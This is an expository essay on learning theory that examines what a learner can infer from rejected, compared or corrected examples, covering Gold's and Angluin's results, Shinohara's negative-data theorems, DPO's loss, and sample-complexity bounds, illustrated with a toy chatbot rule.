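# What a Learner Can and Cannot Infer from Being Shown Only Rejected Behaviour

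## Rejections, comparisons and corrections as three kinds of evidence

Learning from negative evidence means working out which behaviour is acceptable from examples of unacceptable behaviour. Formal learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies what a learner can in principle infer from which data, covers this problem. It also comes up in research on how children acquire language, where researchers disagree about whether a child ever needs to be told that a sentence is wrong. More recently, it has become relevant to people who train language models (the systems behind chatbots), because about half of the responses in a typical preference dataset are included as the worse of a pair.

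A judgement of "bad" can mean that the behaviour breaks a rule, or only that another behaviour would have been better. Sometimes the judge also supplies the behaviour that should have replaced it. These three kinds of evidence support different conclusions, and training methods routinely convert one into another.

### Targets, hypothesis classes and examples

The *target* is the set of acceptable behaviours, which the learner is trying to identify. The learner starts with a *hypothesis class*, the collection of possible targets that it considers. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit*, write each hypothesis as a function that assigns 1 to every item in the hypothesised set and 0 to every item outside it, so learning means finding the right function in a known class. A *positive example* is a behaviour that a teacher shows and marks as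 acceptable, and a *negative example*, or *rejection*, is one that a teacher shows and marks as unacceptable.

Suppose that a chatbot's replies differ only in whether they are accurate or inaccurate, polite or rude, and brief or long, which gives eight possible replies. A hidden rule requires some subset of the features accurate, polite and brief, and allows any reply that has them. Three features have eight subsets, so there are eight possible rules, from the rule that requires nothing (and allows all eight replies) to the rule that requires all three features (and allows one). The true rule is "accurate and polite", which allows two replies, one brief and one long.

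The learner knows that the rule has this form, so its hypothesis class contains only eight of the 256 sets that eight replies can form. The class excludes "accurate or polite" and any rule that forbids brevity.

### One reply and three judgements of it

The chatbot gives a reply that is accurate, rude and long. This is unacceptable under the true rule, and a teacher might respond in three ways.

The teacher may just reject the reply. The learner can then eliminate the two rules that would have allowed it, the one that requires nothing and the one that requires only accuracy. Six rules remain. The learner knows that the correct rule requires politeness, brevity or both, but cannot tell which.

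The teacher may instead give a *correction*, which pairs a rejected behaviour with the acceptable one that should have replaced it. Here, the teacher says the reply should have been accurate, polite and long. This replacement is a positive example, and because it is long, the rule cannot require brevity. That eliminates four more rules, leaving the learner with "polite" and "accurate and polite".

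The teacher may instead make a *comparison*, marking one of two replies as better without marking either as acceptable or unacceptable. For example, the teacher might mark the polite reply from the correction as better than the rude one. Both may be acceptable, because the rule requires only accuracy and the teacher happens to like courtesy, or both may be unacceptable, because the rule also requires brevity. Even if the learner can assume that the teacher never ranks an unacceptable reply above an acceptable one, all eight rules remain possible, since none of them allows the rude version of this reply and forbids the polite version.

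| What the teacher conveys | Rules still possible |
|---|---|
| Accurate, rude, long: unacceptable | 6 |
| Accurate, polite, long is better than accurate, rude, long | 8 |
| Accurate, rude, long: unacceptable; accurate, polite, long: acceptable | 2 |

These counts are specific to this pair of replies and this hypothesis class. A learner with a model of how people choose can also learn more from comparisons, at least about relative merit. But the comparison and the correction here involve the same two replies in the same order, so the difference between eight rules and two comes entirely from the labels.

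Li and colleagues study the reverse case, where the learner has labels but no order. It sees unordered pairs and knows only that exactly one member of each pair is acceptable. In the chatbot case, such a pair would leave the same two rules as the correction, because adding politeness can never spoil a reply under these rules, so the learner can work out the direction. The learner cannot always do this. Suppose there are only two hypotheses, and no item is acceptable under both. One positive example would identify the correct hypothesis, but pairs with one item from each set would fit both, however many the learner saw. Li and colleagues rightly treat the directed comparison, "x is better than y", as a different kind of signal.

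### What a correction can add beyond its two labels

A learner can infer more from a correction if it knows how the teacher chose the replacement. Mousawi, San Pietro and Zilles (2026), in *Learning Shuffle Ideals with Membership Queries and Contrastive Examples*, describe three kinds of query that a learner can make about a word it chooses. In a membership query, the teacher says only whether the word belongs to the target. In a correction query, the teacher accompanies a "no" with a word that does belong. In a contrastive query, the teacher always adds a word of the opposite status, which must be among the nearest such words under a distance measure known to both learner and teacher.

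They give a class that a learner can master with contrastive queries and cannot master with yes-or-no answers. For each number n the class contains the set of all words at least n letters long, and it also contains the empty set. Suppose that a learner relies on bare answers and the target is the empty set. Every answer is "no". At some point the learner has to stop and declare the target empty, having asked about words up to some greatest length. But a target made up of all words longer than that would have produced exactly the same answers, so this learner must get that target wrong. A learner with contrastive queries asks about the word with no letters. If the answer is "no", the nearest acceptable word comes with it, and provided that the measure of distance respects length, that word has exactly n letters. One question is enough. (If there is no acceptable word at all, the teacher reports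 that instead.)

The same is true in the chatbot example. Suppose the teacher rejects a reply that is inaccurate, rude and long, and replaces it with one that is accurate, polite and long. The two labels leave three possible rules: "accurate", "polite" and "accurate and polite". If the learner also knows that the teacher changed as few features as possible, only the true rule, "accurate and polite", is left, because either of the other rules would have required only one change.

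### How one signal turns into another

Corrections in real data are often weaker than the definition requires. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, study what a model can learn when the user of a writing assistant edits its draft. One edit yields three training signals: the edited text as an example to imitate, the pair of texts as a comparison, and the amount of editing as a penalty. They warn that a user may improve a draft but still leave it far from the best response. In that case the edited text is not a positive example, and the edit supports only a comparison.

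*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025) builds this gradual improvement into its method. Annotators mark the passages they dislike and explain why, the model rewrites those passages from left to right, and each adjacent pair of versions becomes a comparison. A half-repaired version is therefore preferred in one pair and rejected in the next. These labels are consistent as comparisons, but they would contradict each other if they meant acceptable and unacceptable. Training on these comparisons worked better than training on ordinary rankings of two responses.

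Research in robotics and simulated control, where much of the theory of feedback developed, mostly defines a correction relative to the original behaviour. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a change that makes a stretch of behaviour better than it was. The simulated teacher's corrections only had to score higher than the original to be kept, and the researchers trained on them with the same loss function they used for comparisons.

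Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat every piece of feedback as a choice from a set of options, made by a person who more or less maximises a *reward*, a number that measures how good a behaviour is. A comparison has two options and gives the learner one inequality, that the chosen behaviour has at least as much reward as the other. In a physical correction of a robot's movement, the options are all the adjustments the person could have made, and the chosen one is at least as good as each of the others, so a single correction can yield many inequalities. In their illustration, a robot has to get past a rug to a goal. A comparison of two paths excludes the reward functions on which walking over the rug is good, and a correction also excludes those on which getting the rug dirty is good. Neither gives any information about the value of the goal, because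 all the paths on offer end there.

Bare rejection is harder to fit into this scheme. Jeon and colleagues model punishment as a choice between what the robot did and what the person expected it to do, so a punishment means that the expected behaviour was at least as good. This turns a rejection into a comparison, but the learner has to guess what the person expected, and its conclusion is only as good as that guess. The scheme's inequalities also contain no threshold, so a learner could satisfy all of them and still not know where acceptable behaviour begins.

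Some methods do the reverse and turn comparisons into labels. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) present a training method that needs only a label of desirable or undesirable on each output. To test it on existing data, they split each comparison into two labelled outputs, marking the better one desirable and the worse one undesirable. In the chatbot example, if annotators preferred an accurate, rude, long reply to an inaccurate, rude, long one, this split would label the first reply desirable even though the true rule forbids it. Models trained this way matched or beat those trained on the pairs, at sizes from 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. The conversion can therefore work well in practice, even though it adds claims the annotators did not make.

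In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on training with preferences, Lambert (2025) follows common usage in calling the two responses in a comparison "chosen" and "rejected". The "rejected" response need not have been judged unacceptable. Lambert reports that the developers of Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 took the chosen responses from Qwen 3 32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen 3 0.6B, so the labels record which model wrote each response. The terms *preferred response* and *dispreferred response* are safer, because they leave "rejection" for behaviour that somebody has marked as unacceptable.

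### Naming the target and producing acceptable behaviour

How much evidence a learner needs also depends on whether it must name the whole target or only behave acceptably. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) showed in *Language Generation in the Limit* that the second can be possible even when the first is not. They used Mark Gold's 1967 model, in which an adversary lists the members of an unknown language one by one and the learner guesses after each which language it is. *Identification in the limit* means that after finitely many examples the learner names the right language and never changes its answer. Gold proved this impossible in general from positive examples alone, even for quite simple families of languages. Kleinberg and Mullainathan instead required only that, from some point on, the learner produce nothing but new members of the language. This is possible for every countable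 list of candidate languages, provided that each language is infinite.

Their simplest example has two candidate languages, the set of all strings and the set of all strings of even length. A learner that has to name the language can guess "even length" and switch if an odd-length string ever appears. It will eventually be right, but no fixed number of examples guarantees that its current guess is right. A learner that only has to produce valid strings avoids this problem, because any new string of even length belongs to both candidates.

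In the chatbot example, the learner can avoid mistakes even more easily. The reply that is accurate, polite and brief satisfies all eight rules, so a learner that always gives it will never be wrong and needs no evidence. (There are only eight possible replies, so we have to drop the requirement that the learner keep producing new ones.) But the learner gives up the range of other acceptable replies. If it mistakes its own habit for the rule, it will conclude that long replies are forbidden, although the true rule allows them. This is *over-restriction*, settling on a rule that forbids acceptable behaviour. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's construction involves the same tradeoff, since it guarantees valid output but only by drawing it from ever thinner parts of the language. Their theorem concerns positive examples, so it does not establish that a learner shown only rejections can do the same.

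### Probabilities, scores and the DPO loss

A language model names no rule. It assigns a probability to each possible response to a prompt, and training changes those probabilities. The model writes a response piece by piece, in units called tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called the *softmax* converts the scores into probabilities. If token i has score $s_i$, its probability is

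$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The exponential makes every probability positive, and dividing by the total makes the probabilities sum to one. The probability of a whole response y to a prompt x is written $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters, the adjustable numbers it uses to compute the scores. It is the product of the probabilities of the response's tokens, each computed given the prompt and the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers work with the *log probability*, which is the sum of the logarithms of the token probabilities. The log probability is zero when the response has probability one, and falls towards minus infinity as that probability approaches zero.

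If the eight chatbot replies are single tokens with equal scores, each has probability 0.125 and log probability −2.08. Raising one reply's score by 1 increases its probability to 0.28. The probability of each other reply falls to 0.103, even though its score hasn't changed, because all eight probabilities share a denominator.

Training proceeds by *gradient steps*. A loss function measures how badly the model does on the training data. Its gradient gives the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest, and a step moves the parameters a short way in the opposite direction:

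$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}(\theta),$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Responses share parameters, so a step taken on account of one response generally changes the scores of others as well. Where the probability goes when a step pushes a response down is a question that the loss function alone does not settle.

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO) is a widely used method for training on comparisons, introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*. It rests on the Bradley–Terry model of choice, under which the probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards. Earlier methods first fitted a separate reward model to the comparisons, then trained the language model to earn high reward without straying far from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues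 noticed that the best solution to this second problem has a known form, from which one can work backwards: the reward of a response equals $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. In a difference between two responses to the same prompt, that extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\sim D}\left[\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right)\right].$$

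Here D is the dataset of comparisons, x is a prompt, $y^+$ is the preferred response, $y^-$ is the dispreferred one, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the dataset. $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained, and the *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the same model before this stage of training, so each fraction measures how much more or less likely a response has become. The logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ turns any number into a probability. The positive number $\beta$ controls how strongly the method keeps the model close to the reference.

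At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss on each pair is −log(1/2), or about 0.69. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and training raises the log probability of the preferred response by 1 and lowers that of the dispreferred response by 1, the quantity inside $\sigma$ becomes 0.2 and the loss falls to about 0.60. The loss would be the same if the two log probabilities had fallen by 1 and 3 respectively, because the formula depends only on the gap between the changes. A model can therefore widen the gap while both responses become less likely. *Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) named this effect *likelihood displacement*.

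## Learning a rule from rejected examples alone

Besides the problem of how training moves probabilities, rejections leave out some information that no learner can recover from them, however much memory or computing power it has. The chatbot example is small enough to show what is missing.

The true rule, "accurate and polite", forbids six of the eight replies. Suppose the teacher rejects a reply that is inaccurate, polite and brief. Every rule that does not require accuracy would have allowed it, so the learner can eliminate four rules. The teacher then rejects a reply that is accurate, rude and brief, which eliminates "accurate" and "accurate and brief". The two remaining rules are "accurate and polite" and the rule that requires all three features.

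Both rules forbid the other four bad replies, since each is inaccurate or rude, so the learner cannot use them to tell the rules apart. The rules disagree only about the reply that is accurate, polite and long. The true rule allows that reply, so a teacher who only rejects will never show it to the learner. If the teacher accepts it, the learner knows which rule is true.

The same thing happens in any hypothesis class. A rejection eliminates a hypothesis only if that hypothesis allows the rejected behaviour, so a hypothesis that allows part of the target and nothing outside it survives every rejection. Positive examples, by contrast, never eliminate a hypothesis that allows the whole target and more.

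The learner could break the tie by always guessing the most permissive remaining rule. Here that gives "accurate and polite", which is right, but only because the teacher happened to show the two replies needed to rule out the more permissive rules. If the teacher had rejected only inaccurate replies, the most permissive remaining rule would have been "accurate", and the learner would have gone on being rude. The policy is guaranteed to work only if the teacher eventually shows enough bad replies to refute every rule that is too permissive. It also requires a single most permissive remaining rule, and some infinite classes of rules never have one.

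### Gold's model and Angluin's tell-tales

Gold's standard of success, identification in the limit, makes it possible to say exactly which classes of rules cannot be learned. The learner must eventually settle on a correct guess, but it is not told when it has done so. The same learner must succeed for every target in the class, because a learner designed for a single known target could succeed by always naming that target.

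Gold compared two sources of information. A *text* lists every member of the target at least once, in any order. An *informant* labels every string as a member or a non-member. According to Gold's abstract, as reproduced in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, an informant is enough for learning the context-sensitive languages, a broad family of formal languages, but a text is not enough even for the regular languages, those that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

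With an informant, the learner can succeed by putting its hypotheses in a list and always guessing the first one that fits every label so far. Each wrong hypothesis ahead of the target disagrees with the target about some string, and that string eventually appears with its label, which rules the hypothesis out. Only finitely many hypotheses come before the target, so the learner eventually guesses the target and keeps that guess. In Li and colleagues' version of Gold's theorem, this method works for every countable class, meaning every class whose members can be put in a list.

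With a text, the method can get stuck on a hypothesis that is too large. The survey *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data* (Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles, 2007) cites Gold's standard example, a class that contains all finite sets and one infinite set. Suppose some learner can identify all the finite sets. An adversary picks one member of the infinite set and repeats it until the learner guesses the set containing only that member. It then adds a second member and repeats both until the learner guesses the pair, and so on. Continued forever, this process lists the whole infinite set, and the learner changes its guess infinitely often.

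In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which classes escape this problem. Her condition is that every set L in the class has a *tell-tale*, a finite subset $T_L$ of L such that no set L′ in the class satisfies

$$T_L \subseteq L' \subsetneq L.$$

Once the learner has seen the tell-tale, it can guess L without the risk that the target is a smaller set inside L, an error that no positive example would reveal. The infinite set in Gold's example has no tell-tale, because each of its finite subsets is also a hypothesis in the class.

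The condition is sufficient because the learner can guess the first hypothesis in its list that contains all the data and whose tell-tale has already appeared. If the learner has to be a computer program, it also needs a procedure that lists the elements of each tell-tale, though the procedure need not indicate when the list is complete. To see why the condition is necessary, suppose that a learner identifies L. As Lange and colleagues explain, there must be some finite sequence of members of L after which no further members of L can change the learner's guess. Otherwise an adversary could keep the guess changing forever. The members in that sequence form a tell-tale, because if a proper subset of L in the class also contained them, the learner would wrongly settle on L when shown that subset.

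### Rejections as positive examples of the complement

Shinohara (1985), in *Inductive Inference from Negative Data*, applied Angluin's theorem to rejections by considering the target's *complement*, the set of strings outside the target. A complete list of rejections is a text for the complement, so a class is learnable from rejections exactly when the class of its members' complements is learnable from positive examples.

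When the learner sees only rejected examples, Angluin's condition requires each target to have a finite set of rejections that rules out every more permissive hypothesis in the class. In the chatbot example, the two replies that the teacher rejected form such a set for "accurate and polite".

Shinohara's Theorem 3 shows that the class of all nonempty finite sets of strings is learnable from positive examples but not from rejections. With positive examples, the learner guesses the set of strings it has seen so far. Once every member has appeared, the guess is correct and no longer changes.

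To see that rejections are not enough, take any target L in the class and any finite set T of rejections. There are infinitely many strings outside L, so at least one of them, x, is not in T. The set L ∪ {x} is still finite and nonempty, so it belongs to the class. It is more permissive than L, and no rejection in T refutes it:

$$L \subsetneq L \cup \{x\}, \qquad T \cap (L \cup \{x\}) = \emptyset.$$

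Since T could be any finite set of rejections, no finite set of L's rejections rules out every more permissive alternative, so the class fails Angluin's condition.

An adversary can exploit this to keep the learner from ever settling on a guess. Suppose the possible replies are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and only reply 0 is acceptable. The adversary rejects other replies until the learner guesses {0}. It then holds back the lowest-numbered bad reply it has not yet rejected, say 7, and goes on rejecting the others in order. The learner would see the same rejections if 7 were acceptable too, so it must eventually guess {0, 7}. The adversary then rejects 7, keeps rejecting replies until the learner returns to {0}, and holds back another. By repeating this, the adversary eventually rejects every reply except 0, as the rules require, while the learner keeps changing its guess.

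Swapping acceptable and unacceptable replies reverses the result. If the learner knows that the teacher forbids at least one reply but only finitely many, rejections are enough to learn the rule, because the learner can guess that everything not yet rejected is allowed. By the same proof, positive examples are not enough. A learner that sees only rejections can therefore learn any finite list of prohibitions but not, in general, a finite list of permissions.

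Much smaller classes can cause the same failure. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) discusses the class consisting of the set of all integers and every set that leaves out exactly one integer. No learner can identify this class from positive examples. Under Shinohara's translation into rejections, either no reply is acceptable or exactly one is. However many replies the teacher has rejected, one of the rest might be acceptable. If the learner knows that exactly one reply is acceptable, it can succeed by always guessing the first reply, in some fixed order, that has not been rejected. The guess will eventually settle on the right reply.

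Charikar and colleagues let the learner make several guesses at a time and count it as successful if, from some point on, one of them is always right. If at most one reply is acceptable, two guesses are enough. One guess is that no reply is acceptable, and the other is that only the first unrejected reply is. If up to two replies may be acceptable, the learner needs three guesses.

### Classes learnable from either kind of example

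Many classes cause no such trouble. Shinohara's Theorem 4 concerns classes in which each string belongs to only finitely many of the sets. Angluin had shown that such classes are learnable from positive examples, and Shinohara proved that they are learnable from rejections too. (He leaves out the set of all strings, which has no rejections to list.)

The proof starts with any member u of the target L. Every hypothesis more permissive than L also contains u, and only finitely many hypotheses contain u, so only finitely many are more permissive than L. Each of these allows at least one string that L forbids. Choosing one such string for each hypothesis gives a finite set of rejections that refutes every more permissive hypothesis, which is what Angluin's condition requires.

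For example, suppose the rule is that every reply must have at least n words, for some n from 1 upwards. A reply of 20 words satisfies only the rules with n up to 20, so the theorem applies. A learner shown accepted replies guesses that n is the length of the shortest one, while a learner shown rejected replies guesses that n is one more than the length of the longest.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. If the rule instead sets a maximum length, a one-word reply satisfies infinitely many of the possible rules. The learner can still succeed from accepted replies alone, by tracking the longest, or from rejected replies alone, by tracking the shortest.

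Every finite class meets the condition, including the rules in the chatbot example once we leave out the one that forbids nothing. This is compatible with the earlier finding that no rejection separates "accurate and polite" from the rule that requires all three features. When "accurate and polite" is the true rule, a learner can identify it in Gold's sense by guessing it and sticking to it. If the stricter rule were true, the teacher would eventually reject the accurate, polite and long reply, and the learner would change its guess. When the guess is correct, that rejection never comes, but the learner never gets confirmation either, because it cannot tell whether the teacher approves of the reply or will reject it later.

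### Acceptable behaviour without the right rule

A learner that cannot identify the target rule may still be able to behave acceptably. Kleinberg and Mullainathan needed an intricate construction to prove this for positive examples, but the proof for rejected examples takes only a few lines.

Take any countable class of nonempty sets and list its members as $H_1, H_2, H_3, \ldots$, with the target at position z. After seeing the rejections $r_1, \ldots, r_t$, the learner guesses the first hypothesis that contains none of them:

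$$m_t = \min\{\, i : H_i \cap \{r_1, \ldots, r_t\} = \emptyset \,\}.$$

The target contains no rejected behaviour, so $m_t$ never exceeds z. A hypothesis that a rejection has refuted stays refuted, so $m_t$ never decreases. Since $m_t$ is a whole number, it must eventually stop changing, at some value m. The hypothesis $H_m$ then contains nothing that the teacher ever rejects. If the teacher eventually rejects every unacceptable behaviour, all the members of $H_m$ are acceptable, and since $H_m$ is nonempty, the learner has at least one acceptable behaviour to choose.

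The argument works even for the nonempty finite sets, which rejections cannot identify. It assumes that the learner can check whether a behaviour belongs to a hypothesis. A learner that must keep producing new behaviours, as in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's setting, also needs every hypothesis to be infinite. The learner never detects that it has reached $H_m$, and it may behave badly for any length of time before then.

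This method can leave the learner with a rule that is too strict. If the learner in the chatbot example puts the rule that requires all three features at the top of its list, it guesses that rule first, no rejection ever refutes it, and the learner permanently rules out half of the acceptable replies. It could avoid this by listing the rules from the most permissive to the strictest, but that may be impossible in an infinite class. For instance, in any list of all the nonempty finite sets, only finitely many sets come before {0}, but infinitely many larger sets contain 0, so some of them must come after it. If the target is one of these later sets, the learner will never reach it.

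The same method makes the opposite error when it is applied to positive examples. The first hypothesis that contains every accepted behaviour may also contain unacceptable ones, and Lange and colleagues point out that a learner cannot detect this overgeneralisation from positive examples alone. They also report that some classes are learnable from positive examples only by programs that sometimes guess too broadly along the way. By Shinohara's exchange of roles, some classes are learnable from rejections only by programs that sometimes guess too strictly. A learner limited to one kind of example would therefore be better served by rejections where a bad action does more harm than a missed opportunity, provided that the rejections are complete.

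A safe learner can still miss much of the target. *Space-Efficient Language Generation in the Limit* (Flammarion, Pabbaraju and colleagues, 2026) counts a learner as successful if its final hypothesis lies inside the target and omits at most a fixed number of strings. It shows that, for regular languages and positive examples, a learner with limited memory can meet this standard while missing only strings below a certain length. The argument for rejections gives no comparable limit, because a hypothesis with a single member can permanently keep the learner from choosing a target with infinitely many.

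### Checking for errors with rejections alone

The closest published work to this argument is on *hallucinations*, the false statements that language models produce. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) ask whether an algorithm can determine if a model ever makes false statements. The target K is the set of true statements, and the set G of statements the model can produce represents the model. The algorithm can check whether any given statement is in G, and it has to decide whether all of G lies inside K. Its answers must be correct from some point on.

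If the detector is given only true statements, detecting false statements in a model's output is exactly as hard as identifying K. The proof uses a detector to identify K. True statements eventually rule out every candidate that omits part of K. Running the detector on each remaining candidate, as if that candidate were a model's output, rules out those that contain something false. The first candidate to pass both tests is K. Most interesting classes cannot be identified from positive examples, so detection is usually impossible too.

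If every statement eventually appears with a label of true or false, detection becomes possible for every countable class. The detector checks whether G contains any statement labelled false, and reports hallucination as soon as it finds one. If G contains a false statement, that statement eventually appears with its label. Otherwise, the detector never reports hallucination. It doesn't use the statements labelled true, so rejected statements alone would be enough. The learner in the previous argument in effect runs this test on each of its own hypotheses in turn and adopts the first that passes.

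Karbasi and colleagues present the theorem as theoretical support for training language models on human feedback, but the proof doesn't fully justify this. The theorem requires a label on every false statement, but human feedback covers only a tiny sample of a model's outputs and often consists of comparisons, which don't label any output as false.

A learner can lose the advantage of rejected examples when they are incomplete, even if it also sees positive examples. In *Safe Language Generation in the Limit*, Anastasopoulos, Ateniese and Kornaropoulos (2026) study a learner that sees every member of a language K and every member of a harmful language H, and must produce strings that are in K but not in H. A string labelled as a member of K may still be unacceptable because it is also in H, and the learner never sees strings outside both languages. They prove that no learner can identify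 the safe strings in general, and that producing safe strings is at least as hard as identifying a language from positive examples.

Their proof that identification is impossible shows the familiar obstacle that no finite number of rejections refutes all the more permissive possibilities. K contains all the integers, so the positive labels carry no information. The safe set is either the positive odd numbers alone, or those together with all negative numbers from some point downwards. Each time the learner guesses that some negative numbers are safe, the adversary reveals that the first of them is harmful. In this case, a learner could stay safe by producing only positive odd numbers. But in their general problem the safe set can be empty, and the learner then has to recognise this and produce nothing. Nor is every unacceptable string revealed. The argument for safe behaviour from rejections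 assumes that the safe set is not empty and that every unacceptable string is revealed.

### What rejections add to positive examples

A learner that sees the whole target still cannot rule out hypotheses that are too broad. In 1985, Shinohara asked whether even one rejection would help, but could not settle the question. The survey *Negative Data in Learning Languages* (Jain and Kinber, 2007) reports his later finding that the learner can learn exactly the same classes when the teacher adds a fixed number of arbitrary rejections.

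The learner can supply these examples itself. Suppose the teacher promises three rejections. The learner can go through all strings in a fixed order and pick the first three that have not yet appeared in the text. If any of them belong to the target, they eventually appear in the text and the learner replaces them. After finitely many replacements, the learner has three genuine non-members, provided that at least three exist. A teacher who may choose any three rejections could have chosen these, so they add nothing the learner could not work out itself.

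Rejections can help far more when the teacher chooses them carefully. Jain and Kinber report that two chosen rejections, added to a full text, are enough to learn every *recursively enumerable* language, meaning one whose members a program can list. Every program and every string has a code number, so the teacher can choose a non-member from whose number the learner can read off a program for the target language. One chosen rejection is enough for all the infinite languages in this class, but not for the whole class.

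The rejected string in this result works as a message, and the learner need not care why it is wrong, so the result has little to do with learning from mistakes. To rule out this trick, the researchers whose work the survey describes allowed other rejections to be mixed in with the chosen ones, so that the learner cannot tell which carry the message. Chosen rejections still help, and each additional one makes more classes learnable. If the teacher may choose any finite number of them, the learner can learn as much as it could from an informant. Randomly chosen rejections can also help, although the survey's example again relies on encoding. In that example, all but finitely many of the non-members encode the target, so a random one almost certainly reveals it.

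*Counterexamples* to the learner's own guesses are a more natural form of help. Whenever the learner guesses a set that contains strings outside the target, the teacher shows it one of them. With a full text and counterexamples, a learner can identify any class in which a program can decide, for each set and each string, whether the string belongs. It does this by guessing the first hypothesis that fits everything it has seen. A wrong hypothesis either omits a string that the text will eventually present or includes one outside the target, in which case the teacher provides a counterexample. For wider classes, where no program can decide membership, counterexamples are sometimes not enough even though a full informant would be.

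Counterexamples can also reduce how often a learner changes its mind. Suppose the target contains every number except one. A learner with only positive examples may have to change its mind any number of times, as each number it suspects turns up among the examples. A learner that gets counterexamples can guess "every number", receive the missing number in reply, and change its mind only once. *Language Learning from Positive Data and Negative Counterexamples* (Jain and Kinber, 2008) shows that it is just as powerful to tell the learner only that its latest guess is too broad, without giving a counterexample.

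Counterexamples would also relax the most demanding assumption in the argument for safe behaviour, which is that the teacher eventually rejects every unacceptable behaviour. A rejection makes a difference only if the learner's current hypothesis allows the rejected behaviour. A teacher who watches that hypothesis and objects whenever it allows something unacceptable therefore gives the same guarantee, without mentioning most of what is forbidden. This does not correct over-restriction, because the teacher never objects to a hypothesis for being too strict.

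### Endless data and real learners

Gold's model seems unrealistic in assuming that an adversary arranges the examples and that the examples never run out. People have long argued about what the model means for children, and Johnson (2004) observes that they disagree even about what Gold's theorem shows.

*On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) replaces the adversary with random sampling. With labelled examples of both kinds, an endless random sample almost surely amounts to a complete informant, and for every countable class the probability of naming the wrong language can fall exponentially as examples accumulate. With only positive examples, however, Charikar and colleagues report that if a class is not identifiable in Gold's model, no learner can bring the probability of error down to zero for every way of sampling the target. Shinohara's exchange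 of roles extends this result to a learner that sees only randomly sampled rejections. To do better, the learner would need to know something about how the teacher picks the examples.

The assumption of endless data matters more. Nobody can show a chatbot every bad reply, and without a complete list, safe behaviour is no longer guaranteed. Suppose the teacher rejects only the inaccurate, polite and brief reply and then stops. One of the four surviving rules is "accurate and brief". A learner that adopts it will give accurate, rude and brief replies, which are unacceptable, and will avoid accurate, polite and long ones, which are fine. Gold's model does not address how many rejections would prevent this.

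The basic limit on rejections, by contrast, applies even without an adversary or endless data. Any set of correct rejections, whatever its size or order, is consistent with every rule stricter than the true one. The learner therefore needs other grounds for allowing more, such as accepted examples, prior assumptions or knowledge of how the teacher works.

Real teachers make mistakes, and some of the results above no longer hold if the teacher makes even one. Li and colleagues consider the class of sets that leave out exactly one item, when a list of positive examples may contain one error. No learner can succeed, because the error could be the missing item, so a list of all items is possible for every target in the class. For rejections, the corresponding class is the one in which exactly one reply is acceptable. This class was easy to learn when rejections were reliable. But if the teacher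 may wrongly reject one reply, the teacher could reject all of them, and the learner couldn't tell which rejection was the mistake.

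## How many rejections are needed

Given unlimited rejections, a learner can eventually work out the chatbot's rules. Two well-chosen rejections were enough when there were three features, but with a hundred features the learner could need more rejections than anyone can supply.

Kearns, Li and Valiant (1994) proved this in *Learning Boolean Formulas* for the same kind of rule with any number of features. Each reply has or lacks each of n features, and the rule requires some subset of them, so there are $2^n$ possible rules. The learner's hypothesis may misclassify a small proportion of the acceptable replies and a small proportion of the unacceptable ones. Their Theorem 12 shows that a learner that sees only unacceptable replies needs on the order of $2^{n/4}$ of them, even if the teacher draws them uniformly from all the unacceptable replies, and whatever form the hypothesis takes. More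 computing power would not reduce this number, because fewer replies would not contain enough information about the rule.

$2^{n/4}$ is 1,024 for 40 features and about 33.5 million for 100. At one rejection per second, the first would take about 17 minutes and the second more than a year. The theorem leaves out a constant factor, so these figures illustrate how quickly the requirement grows but are not exact.

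### Why random failures reveal so little

When a teacher rejects a reply that lacks j features, the learner finds out that the rule requires at least one of those j. This eliminates only the rules that require none of them, which make up a fraction $2^{-j}$ of all possible rules. In the chatbot example, rejecting a reply that lacked two features eliminated a quarter of the rules. With 100 features, a random reply lacks about 50, and rejecting it eliminates about one rule in $10^{15}$.

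The proof turns this into a guarantee that the learner will fail. Consider only the rules that require at least half of the features, which make up at least half of all rules. A random reply satisfies any one of them with probability at most $2^{-n/2}$. In a sample of $2^{n/4}$ random replies, the chance that even one is acceptable is therefore at most

$$2^{n/4} \cdot 2^{-n/2} = 2^{-n/4},$$

which is less than one in a thousand for 40 features. So nearly every sample of this size consists entirely of failures under nearly all of these rules, and the learner cannot tell which of them produced it.

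The barest acceptable reply under a rule has the features that rule requires and no others. Every possible reply is the barest acceptable reply for exactly one rule, so the rules that fit the sample correspond to nearly half of all possible replies. To be right about the barest reply under each of these rules, a learner would have to accept all of those replies. But almost every reply is unacceptable under the true rule, so this learner would wrongly accept nearly half of the bad ones. If it accepts only a few replies instead, it rejects the barest acceptable reply under most of the rules that could be true.

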